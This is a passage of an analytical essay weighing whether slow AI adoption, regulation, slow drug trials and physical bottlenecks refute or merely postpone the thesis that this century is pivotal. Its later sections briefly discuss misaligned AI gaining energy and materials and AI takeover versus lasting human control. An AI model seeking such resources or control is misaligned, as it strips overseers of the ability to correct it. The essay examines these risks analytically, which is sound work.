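But the J-curve can account for only a limited amount of unmeasured growth. For one percentage point of growth to go unmeasured in a year, uncounted investment has to rise that year by about 1% of output, or roughly $300 billion in the United States. For a point a year to go unmeasured for three years, it would have to reach about 3% of output, equivalent to more than an hour of every worker's week, which is a lot but perhaps possible. Five points a year for three years would require about 15% of output, and executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week are very unlikely to be overlooking a reorganisation on that scale. The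 J-curve is therefore a reasonable defence of the view that AI's effect is somewhat larger than it looks, but it can't explain why explosive growth would be missing from the statistics if it had already begun.

Executives seem to expect AI to raise productivity modestly after a lag. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had mostly seen no effect so far, but they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. The executives' productivity forecast works out to just under half a percentage point a year, within the range of the ten-year forecasts. Executives know much more about their own plans than about what AI will be able to do in three years.

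### How to tell a lag from a small effect

For the first few years, national figures look nearly the same whether AI's effect on productivity is delayed or small. Economists could tell the two apart much sooner with records of individual firms. The Census Bureau's latest AI questions cover training, changes to workflow and investment in new technology, and economists could link the answers to each firm's later output and hours worked.

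If the J-curve is right, productivity at firms that adopted AI in 2023 and 2024 should dip at first and then rise above that of similar firms that waited, and the firms that spent most on reorganising should end up furthest ahead. If AI's effect is small, even firms that reorganised thoroughly should gain little. Researchers would need to compare each firm with its own record before adoption, because Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were already more likely to use AI.

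New companies offer a better test because they can organise themselves around AI from the start and should avoid most of the delay. If companies founded in 2025 and built around AI produce no more per worker by 2028 than companies founded a few years earlier did at the same age, slow reorganisation would be a poor explanation for the lack of gains.

A third possibility is that AI was too weak to help much until recently. If so, firms that adopted late should catch up with early adopters almost at once, because both get a better model on the same day. Under the J-curve, latecomers would still need years to reorganise. Data on hours of use would also help test whether there is a lag. If people go from using AI for an hour or two a week to using it for most of the day, and output per worker still barely changes after several years, a lag will be a very hard explanation to defend.

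## Regulation, laboratory work and construction as limits

National productivity figures average over every industry, so they can't show where growth would stall if AI kept improving. Some objectors look at individual industries and argue that law, custom and slow physical work hold back housing, medicine and energy much more than a lack of ideas does. If they are right, AI that mainly supplies ideas would change these industries slowly.

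### Industries that already know how to do better

In 2019 the economist Eli Dourado identified health, housing, energy and transport as the sectors that most needed faster productivity growth. Together they make up over a third of American GDP, according to *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023), an essay in The Gradient by the journalist Arjun Ramani and the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang. In an online question-and-answer session, *Eli Dourado AMA* (2023), Dourado blames man-made obstacles that are not specific to AI.

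Housing is his clearest case. He told City Journal (2024) that Americans could build far more homes with existing technology if policy allowed it. He thinks nuclear regulation also stops engineers from learning from tests. SpaceX began developing Starship with a crude test vehicle that hopped a short way and landed. A nuclear company couldn't build a rough $5 million reactor in the desert in three months, because it needed a full licence before it could test anything. AI might design a better reactor, but the same rule would stop anyone from collecting the data to check it.

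Dourado, though, doesn't think such rules would delay a real breakthrough for very long. When a reader asked him to choose between ideal laws and a set of enormous scientific advances under today's laws, he chose the advances. He expected cures for cancer and ageing to get past the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, "in several years". He thought nanotechnology would spread quickly because no agency regulates it. He valued ideal laws at perhaps ten years of research or more. Delays of that length could keep much of a compressed transition from happening within its decade, but would matter much less for new industries that nobody regulates yet.

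Ramani and Wang list a wider set of hurdles and argue that AI must clear all of them to transform the economy. In their example, AI makes people 100 times as fast at writing essays but no faster at constructing buildings, and the economy only doubles. Output also doubles in the task model from the section on growth theory if writing is half the economy, σ is 0.5 and no writers become builders. If writers can become builders, output rises about 3.3-fold. Ramani and Wang also cite London Underground drivers, who earn nearly twice the national median although the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades.

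Some of Ramani and Wang's technical doubts have not held up well. They thought it significant that OpenAI wouldn't train GPT-5 for some time, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The point about train drivers, however, doesn't depend on how good AI is.

The economist Tyler Cowen says in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that none of his views rest on pessimism about what AI models can do. He expects government and the sectors it subsidises, which already make up a large part of GDP, to adopt AI slowly and use it badly, and he offers university faculty senates as an example. He also expects the Baumol effect to increase these sectors' share of the economy.

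Cowen also argues that people will become the weakest members of any team that includes AI. Better models may add little, because the people working with them can't use the extra ability. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, and says this would make the world very different within a few decades. Measured by income alone, the difference would be modest, with people about 16% richer after thirty years than they would otherwise have been.

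### A drug from discovery to approval

Cowen's main example is medicine. He says that even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the FDA's rate of approval would still limit how many reached patients.

Drug discovery starts with a target, usually a molecule in the body that a drug might act on, and ends with a candidate to test. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, and a candidate to treat it, rentosertib. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that this took 18 months instead of the usual three to four years. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, a Turkish news report, says that going from discovery to human testing usually takes four to five years and took Insilico less than two.

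Insilico then tested the drug in a small 12-week trial of 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 ml more air than before, while those on placebo lost 62.3 ml, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico’s AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. That article relied on the company's first announcement. DonanımHaber, describing the later journal article, gives the placebo loss as 20.3 ml, which cuts the drug's apparent advantage from about 161 ml to 119 ml. The difference illustrates why regulators want larger trials before approving a drug.

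Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI but doesn't explain how much of the design AI did. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns the drug, has results from nearly 3,000 patients. It took the main measurements after 16 weeks of treatment but tracked patients' skin for up to a year.

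The last stage is review. In December 2025 Takeda reported that both of its main trials had succeeded, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). Even with a priority review, Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. That would be about 12 to 15 months after it reported the trial results, not much less time than Insilico needed to find its candidate. Takeda spent part of that time preparing its application, and AI might shorten that part.

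The table estimates how much the total time would fall if discovery took no time. It uses 4.5 years for the usual path from discovery to human testing (the middle of DonanımHaber's range) and two years for the same path with current AI. The time from first human test to approval varies a lot between drugs, so the figures in the first column are assumptions.

| Trials and approval (assumed) | Usual total | Total at AI's present speed | Total with instant discovery | Time saved by instant discovery |
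|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.5 years | 7 years | 5 years | 47% |
| 8 years | 12.5 years | 10 years | 8 years | 36% |
| 10 years | 14.5 years | 12 years | 10 years | 31% |

In the middle row, a drug would reach patients 1.6 times as fast if discovery took no time. If Insilico's speed is typical of what AI can do, AI has already achieved more than half of that time saving. For a tenfold speed-up, the entire process would have to take about fifteen months, and zasocitinib may need that long for its final wait alone.

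A long delay for each drug doesn't by itself limit how many drugs arrive each year. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and companies tested them all at once, ten times as many drugs would eventually reach patients each year. But if trials and review took eight years, the increase would begin only in the ninth year of a ten-year transition. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* puts the industry's spending on human trials at about $140 billion a year, so ten times as many trials would cost $1.4 trillion a year at today's prices, or roughly 1% of the world's output. Governments and patients might well pay that for very good drugs. Finding enough patients for the trials would be harder, especially for rare diseases.

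KSL cites a McKinsey report that found spending on AI for drugs goes mainly to molecule design, where AI works best, rather than to the lengthy trials that hold the industry back. Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug-discovery company, has raised at least $7.7 billion without yet testing a drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. This is some evidence against Besiroglu's expectation that investors would concentrate on whatever limits production, though investors may be waiting until AI is more useful in trials.

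### AI advice and unskilled hands

AI could ease a shortage of experimenters by directing people who have never worked in a laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like this, and suggest that AI scientists might manage human workers who have moved into running experiments. In the growth models, the gains from automating office work also depended on how well displaced workers could learn other jobs.

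The best direct evidence comes from research on a different worry, that AI could help novices misuse biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have only the web, with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day in a laboratory on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

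The main test was whether participants could complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

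Measures of partial progress are more favorable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, and a very large effect is unlikely.

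The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

These models are now more than a year old. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes about sequences, and a model that could watch through a camera and correct someone's technique might replace the videos. The trial also gave participants less help than a sensible employer would, since a company that wanted more laboratory workers would have experienced staff teach them. The trial is therefore good evidence of a large gap in mid-2025 between knowing about laboratory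 work and being able to do it, but weak evidence about how fast laboratories could train new people in 2027.

### Electricity for AI itself

AI developers depend on slow construction too. *The Law of Energy Abundance* (2025), an article in the North Carolina Law Review, discusses rising American demand for electricity, partly from data centres, at a time when coal plants have been closing because gas and renewables are cheaper. A company can order more chips fairly quickly, but running them also requires generating the power and building the lines to carry it.

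In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs. At the recent growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, that would take only about six years. Their conservative case assumes that training runs have already reached these limits.

But in the same case, the hardware for running finished models grows 1,000-fold, and that hardware needs electricity too. More efficient chips would provide some of that growth, but probably not all of it. If this hardware didn't grow at all, growth would come only from better software, which they put at about 10,000-fold over the decade. They say a century of progress in a decade requires exactly that much, after allowing for slow experiments. A complete freeze on computing hardware would therefore leave their argument with no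 margin, but wouldn't quite defeat it. In practice, companies would surely keep adding some hardware, but software would probably also improve more slowly, because researchers test new methods by running them on chips.

### Whether more thinking can make up for slow experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that high-energy physics and drug development will speed up less than mathematics. Their main reply is that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't determine its speed. Even if medicine made no progress, the world could get a century's worth of technology in a decade from mathematics, computer science and areas that rely on simulation.

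The averaging argument works only if the fast-moving fields are important enough and advance quickly enough. If half of all technology, weighted by importance, made no progress, the other half would have to advance twenty times as fast as now to give a tenfold average. The argument also supports only the claim about technology, not a matching change in the economy, because slow sectors make up a large part of the economy.

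They also expect AI to replace some experiments with simulations. KSL describes an early example. In July 2026 the start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several drug trials whose results nobody yet knew, and by October it had been right about five of six. This is encouraging, but tossing a coin would do as well about one time in nine. The start-up wrongly predicted success for a heart drug that then failed in a large trial. Each such simulation takes a month or less, but companies still have to run the real trial.

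Even so, AI could help a great deal by predicting which drugs will fail, and picking better candidates this way may do more for medicine than finding them sooner. Regulators approve only about 12% of the drugs that companies test in people. If companies could identify every failure in advance, the same number of trials would produce about eight times as many drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports, from limited data, that companies built around AI get 45% of their drugs through mid-stage trials, compared with 29% for the industry. If success rates at other stages stayed the same, that would raise the overall approval rate from 12% to about 19%.

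When experiments are unavoidable, MacAskill and Moorhouse think people would spend the equivalent of millions of years of research on choosing the most informative ones, and run many of them in parallel. They allow a factor of ten for the remaining delays, but give little reason for not allowing more. If extra thinking can partly replace experiments, a different factor wouldn't matter much, because their forecast exceeds the requirement by so much. But if research has strong bottlenecks, the size of that surplus is irrelevant. Running experiments in parallel also doesn't speed up a project in which each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

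Robots could eventually do the physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general-purpose robots of early 2025 to extremely drunk people, but expected better AI to improve their control and mass production to cut their cost. As a precedent for falling costs, they cite solar power, whose price fell more than 200-fold while installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, or about 27% for each doubling of capacity. If robot prices followed the same pattern, a tenfold fall would take about a 150-fold increase in the number ever built. That is plausible for an industry that starts small, but solar power's growth and price decline took almost half a century. Robots also can't shorten the time a patient's lungs take to respond to a drug.

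### Which delays are physical and which are choices

Most of the obstacles in these sectors combine physical limits with rules and habits that people could change.

| Sector | Mostly physical | Mostly chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | How long a treatment takes to work; how many patients exist | How many trials regulators require; how long reviews last |
| Housing | Construction work | Planning rules |
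| Energy | Building power stations and lines | Licences and permits |
| Public services | Care that needs somebody present | Staffing rules; slow adoption |

Trial lengths give a rough estimate of how much of the wait for a new drug is time needed to treat patients. Insilico's trial treated patients for 12 weeks, and other companies' later trials of drugs for the same lung disease ran for 52 weeks. Together that is about fifteen months of treatment, plus some time for early safety tests. If trials and approval take eight years, well over half of that time goes on planning, recruiting, analysing results and waiting for decisions. A drug meant to slow ageing would need far longer treatment, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the effect.

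An emergency can sharply reduce the part of the delay that institutions choose. In 2020 the FDA held its key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites even this gap as an example of institutional delay, possibly caused by a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Takeda will have waited more than a year for the equivalent decision, on a drug that far fewer people need urgently.

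American regulators have recently tried to speed up ordinary cases as well. In February 2026, BioWorld's *Changing US FDA trial default a global matter* reported that the FDA would by default ask for one main trial of a new drug. The change may save more money than time. Takeda reported its two main zasocitinib trials together, so dropping one would probably not have brought the result forward by much, though it would have freed patients for other trials. Under a separate voucher scheme, the FDA approved two cancer drugs 44 and 55 days after the companies applied, according to BioWorld's *Viridian sinks on top-line phase III elegrobart data in TED*, but all four of the scheme's approvals by then were supplementary. By late 2026 the scheme was reportedly winding down. The FDA has continued to reject drugs without enough evidence, including a lung cancer treatment that hadn't clearly helped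 patients live longer.

Competition between countries might loosen rules further. If one government let companies build reactors or test drugs much faster, its citizens would benefit first and companies would move there, so other governments would feel pressure to follow. This seems most likely for goods that a country can make and use at home, such as electricity. Drug companies want to sell everywhere, and BioWorld points out that foreign regulators and insurers may still expect more than one trial. A company may therefore run the extra trial even if one country doesn't require it.

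AI could also lengthen regulatory delays. Ramani and Wang quote the journalist Callum Williams, who imagines a homeowner taking five minutes to write a 1,000-page objection to a planning application with GPT-4. Somebody would then have to answer the objection, and officials could use AI to do so only if the law allowed it.

A delay that people choose can still be hard to end, and it can last longer than one with a physical cause. The people who benefit from a rule usually defend it, and many rules protect something that voters value, such as safe medicines or a quiet street. London, for example, has kept drivers on its trains for decades after engineers could have automated at least some of their work.

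## Whether slow impact refutes the pivotal-century thesis or postpones it

Rules as durable as London's could make a forecast for 2035 wrong but barely affect one for 2100. Karnofsky's thesis covers the whole century, and in 2021 he gave transformative AI only about even odds of arriving by 2060. If growth took off in 2060, forecasts of a compressed transition in the 2030s would have been badly wrong, but his would have been about right. Whether the objections refute his thesis depends on which step of the argument each one affects, and whether it makes the predicted change later, smaller or impossible.

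### Four premises

The thesis rests on roughly four premises:

1. This century, developers build AI that can do nearly everything people do to advance science and technology.
2. This AI makes science and technology advance much faster.
3. The new technology transforms the economy, or at least changes who holds power, before 2100.
4. Later generations can't easily undo the result.

The compressed transition doesn't depend on premise 4, but it requires the rest of the change to happen within about ten years. In the table, "delays" means that the same change comes later, "shrinks" that a smaller change comes, and "blocks" that the change never comes. The entries are judgements, and some are less certain than others.

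| Objection | 1. Capable AI | 2. Faster research | 3. Economy or power | 4. Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Delays, if AI must learn on the job | Delays slightly | Delays | Shrinks, if rivals can catch up |
| Regulation | Delays, if it covers AI development | Delays, mostly in medicine and energy | Delays | Shrinks, if it keeps people in charge |
| Physical work and experiments | Delays, through power and chips | Shrinks in many fields | Delays until robots improve | No clear effect |
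| Tasks that people do for now | No effect | Shrinks until AI takes them over | Delays | No clear effect |
| Tasks that will always need people | Blocks full automation | Blocks unlimited acceleration | Blocks explosive growth if there are enough of them | No clear effect |
| Low ten-year productivity estimates | No effect | No effect | Shrinks the change expected by about 2035 | No effect |

The last row has so little effect because estimates such as Acemoglu's leave out faster research and stop after ten years.

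Slow adoption could delay capable AI itself. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits how fast AI can progress. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asks whether AI could instead learn where data is easy to collect and apply the lessons elsewhere. Nobody knows how well that will work. But AI research is also a real task, and AI companies can collect data on it without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. Narayanan's limit therefore seems weakest in AI research, the field that matters most for premise 2.

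Only tasks that will always need people could block the change outright, and only if there are enough of them. Ten years of growth at 20% would multiply output by about 6.2. In Jones and Tonetti's model with σ = 0.3, infinitely productive machines could not achieve this if people kept more than about 28% of tasks, measured by cost, even if all displaced workers and equipment moved to those tasks. If none moved, a human share of about 1.4% would be enough to prevent it. Both figures come from rearranging the model's formula and leave out people getting better at their own work. A permanent human share of 5% might therefore block explosive growth or hardly matter, depending mostly on how well people can change jobs.

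It is hard to name many tasks or resources that would limit growth permanently. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu wanted anyone making this kind of argument to show that the resource is vital to the economy, that even advanced technology can't replace it, and that no effort could increase its supply tenfold. Land in central London probably isn't vital to the economy, and the supply of energy probably could be increased tenfold.

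Human preferences are a better candidate. Clancy mentions live concerts, teaching in person, and the wish to keep humans in charge of politics and the courts. An economy that spent most of its income on such things could grow slowly while machines did nearly all the research, farming and fighting. Few people would call that century normal, so premise 3 can hold without explosive growth. Ruling out explosive growth therefore refutes less of the thesis than one might expect.

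oliviahelens makes a related point about the labour market. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether it will be unrecognisable in 2035. But her question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and she doesn't think a gradual start tells us much about that.

### Karnofsky's weak point and his reply

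In his post on the weakest point of the series, Karnofsky imagines AI that can propose experiments but can't run them, that can run them but can't get regulatory clearance, or that has to wait a long time for results. He acknowledges that any of these limits could lead to much less growth, that his conclusions need extreme levels of automation, and that he hasn't explained how AI could do every step of research quickly.

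The gap also affects Karnofsky's dates. His series relies partly on surveys that asked experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. He suspects that some respondents imagined something slightly weaker, such as AI with human-level intellect that people don't trust with certain jobs. If so, AI powerful enough for his argument would arrive later than the survey dates.

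He probably concedes too much on premise 2. Benjamin Jones's formulas imply that automating 99% of researchers' tasks could still produce a century of progress in a decade, though it would not make progress accelerate without limit.

Karnofsky replies that automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop better and better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. Each helps make more of the others, so energy, materials and computing power could all grow explosively.

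This argument holds up fairly well in a simple example. Suppose automation removes 99% of the human work in making a solar panel, and people can't do the remaining 1% any faster. The same workforce can then make 100 times as many panels. If output doubles every year, the industry reaches that limit in under seven years and stalls for lack of people. But solar manufacturing employs a small part of the workforce, so it could hire from other industries, which the economy as a whole can't do. With ten times as many workers, solar output could rise a thousandfold before it stalled.

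The reply is weaker on rules and materials. Solar farms need land and grid connections, mines need licences, and nobody has yet manufactured anything in space on a large scale. Cheap panels and computers also don't provide nursing care, so GDP might rise much less than energy production. But Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on explosive GDP growth. He worries that misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers didn't intend, could gain dangerous amounts of energy and materials. His other example is digital people, and he accepts that these would also require AI to speed up neuroscience, where slow experiments could again limit progress.

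### How a delay ends

Besiroglu argues that bottlenecks may make explosive growth later but more sudden. While a few tasks hold output down, machines keep improving at everything else, and automating the last tasks allows those accumulated improvements to raise output.

The task model supports the first half of this. The table, calculated from the formula at σ = 0.3, compares the gain from perfecting the first 5% of tasks with the gain from perfecting another 5% when people do only 10% of tasks.

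| | First 5% of tasks | Half of the last 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers idle | 2% | 35% |
| Displaced workers and equipment moved | 8% | 169% |

Whether growth is sudden depends on how long the later step takes. If firms automate 2% of the remaining tasks a year, about the historical rate, halving those tasks takes 34 years, and even the 169% gain comes to just under 3% a year. If halving them takes two years, output grows by 64% a year. Besiroglu's case for sudden growth therefore requires the last obstacles to be overcome at about the same time. That might happen if most of them share one cause, such as the lack of a good general-purpose robot. Clancy expects many unrelated obstacles and thinks solving old problems usually creates new ones. On his view, the delay ends too gradually for anyone to notice a break.

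Tom Davidson, whose research on the speed of AI progress Besiroglu cites, accepts that bottlenecks will slow things down but thinks the world could still jump forward by a century. In his example, AI as capable as people arrives in 2035 and finds a cure for cancer that people would have found in 2200. If trials and manufacturing take five years, patients get the cure in 2040, 160 years early, and with a twenty-year delay they still get it 145 years early.

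The date of 2200 is invented, but the reasoning is sound for a delay of fixed length. It works less well when the limit is on how much can be done each year. Suppose AI finds 1,000 good drugs in 2035, and hospitals have enough patients and staff to finish testing 50 a year. The first batch would arrive promptly, but the last would arrive twenty years later. The transition in medicine would then no longer be compressed, though 1,000 new drugs by the late 2050s would still be remarkable.

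Davidson also expects AI to find ways around the limits. It might verify drugs so reliably that regulators stop requiring human trials, or that patients buy the drugs in countries that allow it. But regulators would first have to check the new method against real trials, which takes years. His other suggestion, which needs no new science, is that 100 million very competent remote workers could plan every step of making and distributing a Covid vaccine. That could plausibly have saved months in 2021, when manufacturing was a real constraint.

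### Why harms could come before benefits

Charles Jones thinks weak links delay the large gains from AI because growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. If a product takes 20 steps and AI perfects 17, the other three still limit output. Harm doesn't face the same delay because one failure can be enough to cause it. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, although the rest of the shuttle worked. Similarly, somebody who wants to stop production of the 20-step product needs to break only one step.

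The task model illustrates how large this asymmetry could be, though its figures are not forecasts of any real attack. At σ = 0.3, infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output if workers stayed where they were. If an attack instead destroyed 90% of what software does, output would fall by about half for as long as the damage lasted. At σ = 0.5, the same attack would reduce output by 15%. Anyone who uses a low σ to argue that AI's benefits will be small should also expect serious damage when something essential fails.

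Attackers have weak links too, and Jones's argument gives this little attention. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones imagines someone paying $20 a month for an AI that designs a lethal virus, and compares this to giving eight billion people a red button. But making a virus takes laboratory skill, and the mid-2025 trial of novices found no clear evidence that AI supplies it. Jones's argument fits hacking better, because software can carry out much of the attack. His May 2026 slides list Anthropic's Mythos and automated software engineering directly under the warning that "harms can come quickly".

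Hacking and military use are two of several decisive uses of AI that don't require millions of firms to change how they work. A single government could adopt AI for planning, intelligence or cyber operations, and in a war it might set aside rules that slow everyone else down. The loyal automated army that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would take longer, because factories would have to build it and defence ministries tend to buy equipment slowly. But military advantage is relative, so a modest lead over the other side could be enough.

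AI companies can also use AI in their own research long before most offices adopt it. They build the tools, employ people who like using them, and need few outside permits to try a new training method. But they need chips for experiments, and it is unclear how much this limits them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two are substitutes, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When they allowed for the growing size of leading models, which means frontier experiments need more computing power, the two became complements, so a shortage of chips would soon limit what extra researchers could do. Data on four companies are not enough to show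 which model is right, so an acceleration inside AI companies remains possible but far from certain.

### What the sceptics reply

In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about jobs rests on the speed of diffusion. Their argument about misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, so one can accept the first argument and reject the second. The large body of evidence on slow adoption therefore supports their view of the labour market much more than their view of catastrophic risk.

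AI also helps defenders. A software company can use it to find a flaw before attackers do, then send a correction to every customer. But many defences depend on diffusion. A hospital that takes ten years to replace its old computers leaves them open to attack for ten years, and attackers can use AI in the meantime. Slow adoption therefore helps attackers when thousands of organisations must each protect themselves, though it matters much less when a few suppliers can protect everyone.

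Their second reply, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, is that people who worry about catastrophe often confuse what an AI system is capable of with the power it has. An AI may have the skills to run a bank without having access to any accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most control even when AI is very advanced, and they think controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs.

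This is a good answer to anyone who predicts an AI takeover from test scores. It is less reassuring about governments and large companies, which already have power and can give AI access to whatever they control. Hackers take access without permission, and owners may hand over control because it is profitable. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* observes that people moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and asks what role will remain for people if machines take over mental work too. If people stop making most decisions, their formal right to overrule AI may not mean much in practice.

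The third reply is that slow change gives people time to adapt. A Princeton summary of Jones and Tonetti's talk describes explosive growth arriving after a 75-year delay and suggests that humanity may use the time to deal with inequality, politics and existential risk. Counted from 2026, that delay would end in 2101, just after the century in Karnofsky's thesis.

A slower transition weakens some reasons for expecting a permanent outcome but not others. If rivals have decades to catch up, a first mover is less likely to claim resources permanently. Voters also have more time to notice and correct mistakes. But an automated army would be as loyal to a dictator in 2080 as in 2035, and AI copies could preserve a regime's values just as exactly. Delay reduces these last two risks only if people use the time to prevent them.

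### Whether any evidence could count against the thesis

If slow growth in 2035 or even 2045 only postpones the change, a critic may fairly ask what would count against the thesis. The objection has some force, but Karnofsky gave dates, and they imply how much he should change his mind. The table treats his odds for transformative AI as odds for PASTA, and uses his minimum of 50% for the chance that PASTA would make this the most important century for humans.

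| Situation | Chance of PASTA by 2100 | Chance of the most important century for humans |
|---|---|---|
| His view in 2021 | 67% | 33% |
| No PASTA by 2036 | 63% | 31% |
| No PASTA by 2060 | 33% | 17% |

The pivotal-century thesis can be tested, but only slowly. A decade without major impact from AI should hardly lower the probability assigned to it, and four such decades should halve that probability. This is little help to anyone who has to decide what to do in 2026. The sceptics' view is similarly hard to test, because if transformation takes "decades", both an uneventful 2035 and a dramatic 2055 would fit it.

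Clancy unintentionally proposed a better test at the end of the debate, when he suggested that he and Besiroglu meet again once GDP per person had tripled. Starting from 2023, tripling would take about 55 years at 2% annual growth and about six years at 20%.

Testing the premises individually could provide earlier evidence. If AI does nearly all the work in some field that needs only computers, and after several years the field is advancing no faster than before, that would count against premise 2. If such fields speed up tenfold while firms go on automating about 2% of their remaining tasks a year, that would count against premise 3, at least as a claim about the economy. Premise 4 is the hardest to test, because nobody alive in 2100 will be able to confirm that an arrangement lasts for a million years. The case for it has to rest on the reasons for expecting permanence, each judged separately.

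People may also keep the thesis and change its date without saying so. Someone who predicted a compressed transition by 2035 was wrong if none has happened by then, even if the change comes in 2060. If they claim they meant the later date all along, critics can fairly call the thesis untestable.

### What delay changes for priorities

Delay matters most for policies on jobs. If office work disappears over thirty years, governments can watch the payroll data, try programmes and drop the ones that fail. Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Retraining works better when change is slow, because it takes years and does little for someone whose next job is about to disappear too. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) argues that the case for starting now doesn't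 depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them or create new ones.

Economic statistics would give little warning of a cyberattack or a breakthrough inside an AI company. Output per hour could grow at 2% a year until the day of the attack. Governments that want warning need to test what new models can do and find out how far AI companies have automated their own research.

Slow adoption also gives less time for safety work than slower development would. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the value of extra months, using judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months at full speed. Requiring developers to make a documented case for safety, which is modelled as a 12-month pause at the start, lowers the chance to 40%, or by about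 three percentage points per month. The inputs are guesses, and different ones would give a different value. But these extra months come before AI becomes dangerous, whereas slow adoption by law firms and hospitals comes mostly afterwards. Slow adoption could still help indirectly by reducing the revenue that pays for larger models, though AI companies' revenue has so far grown very fast.

Pausing AI progress would cost less if the low growth forecasts are right. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, as Cowen guesses, a one-year pause would leave people about 0.5% poorer than they would have been. If AI would have raised growth from 2% to 20%, the same pause would leave them about 15% poorer. Sceptics who expect small gains therefore have less economic reason than enthusiasts to oppose a pause, although they may doubt that there is much danger to avoid.

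Health complicates this, because a year's pause could also delay every cure by a year. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's contribution to health might matter more than its effect on growth. In one version of Jones's deliberately simple model, people would accept a 0.5% chance of extinction in return for 10% annual growth, but a 25% chance if AI also halved death rates. The risk people would accept in the model therefore depends heavily on what AI does for medicine, where trials delay the benefits.

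Jones thinks the case for spending on safety holds even if the large changes take thirty years. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Spread over forty, the same total is half as much each year. The 1% is an example, and the calculation assumes that spending removes the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do. He suggests that $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP, would be easy to justify, and guesses that companies were spending about $1 billion in 2025.

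*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* expects the opposite but reaches a partly similar conclusion. Because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects are hard to predict, they want institutions that can respond to surprises, an approach they call resilience. Backup systems for hospitals and power grids would be useful whether an attack comes in 2028 or 2058.

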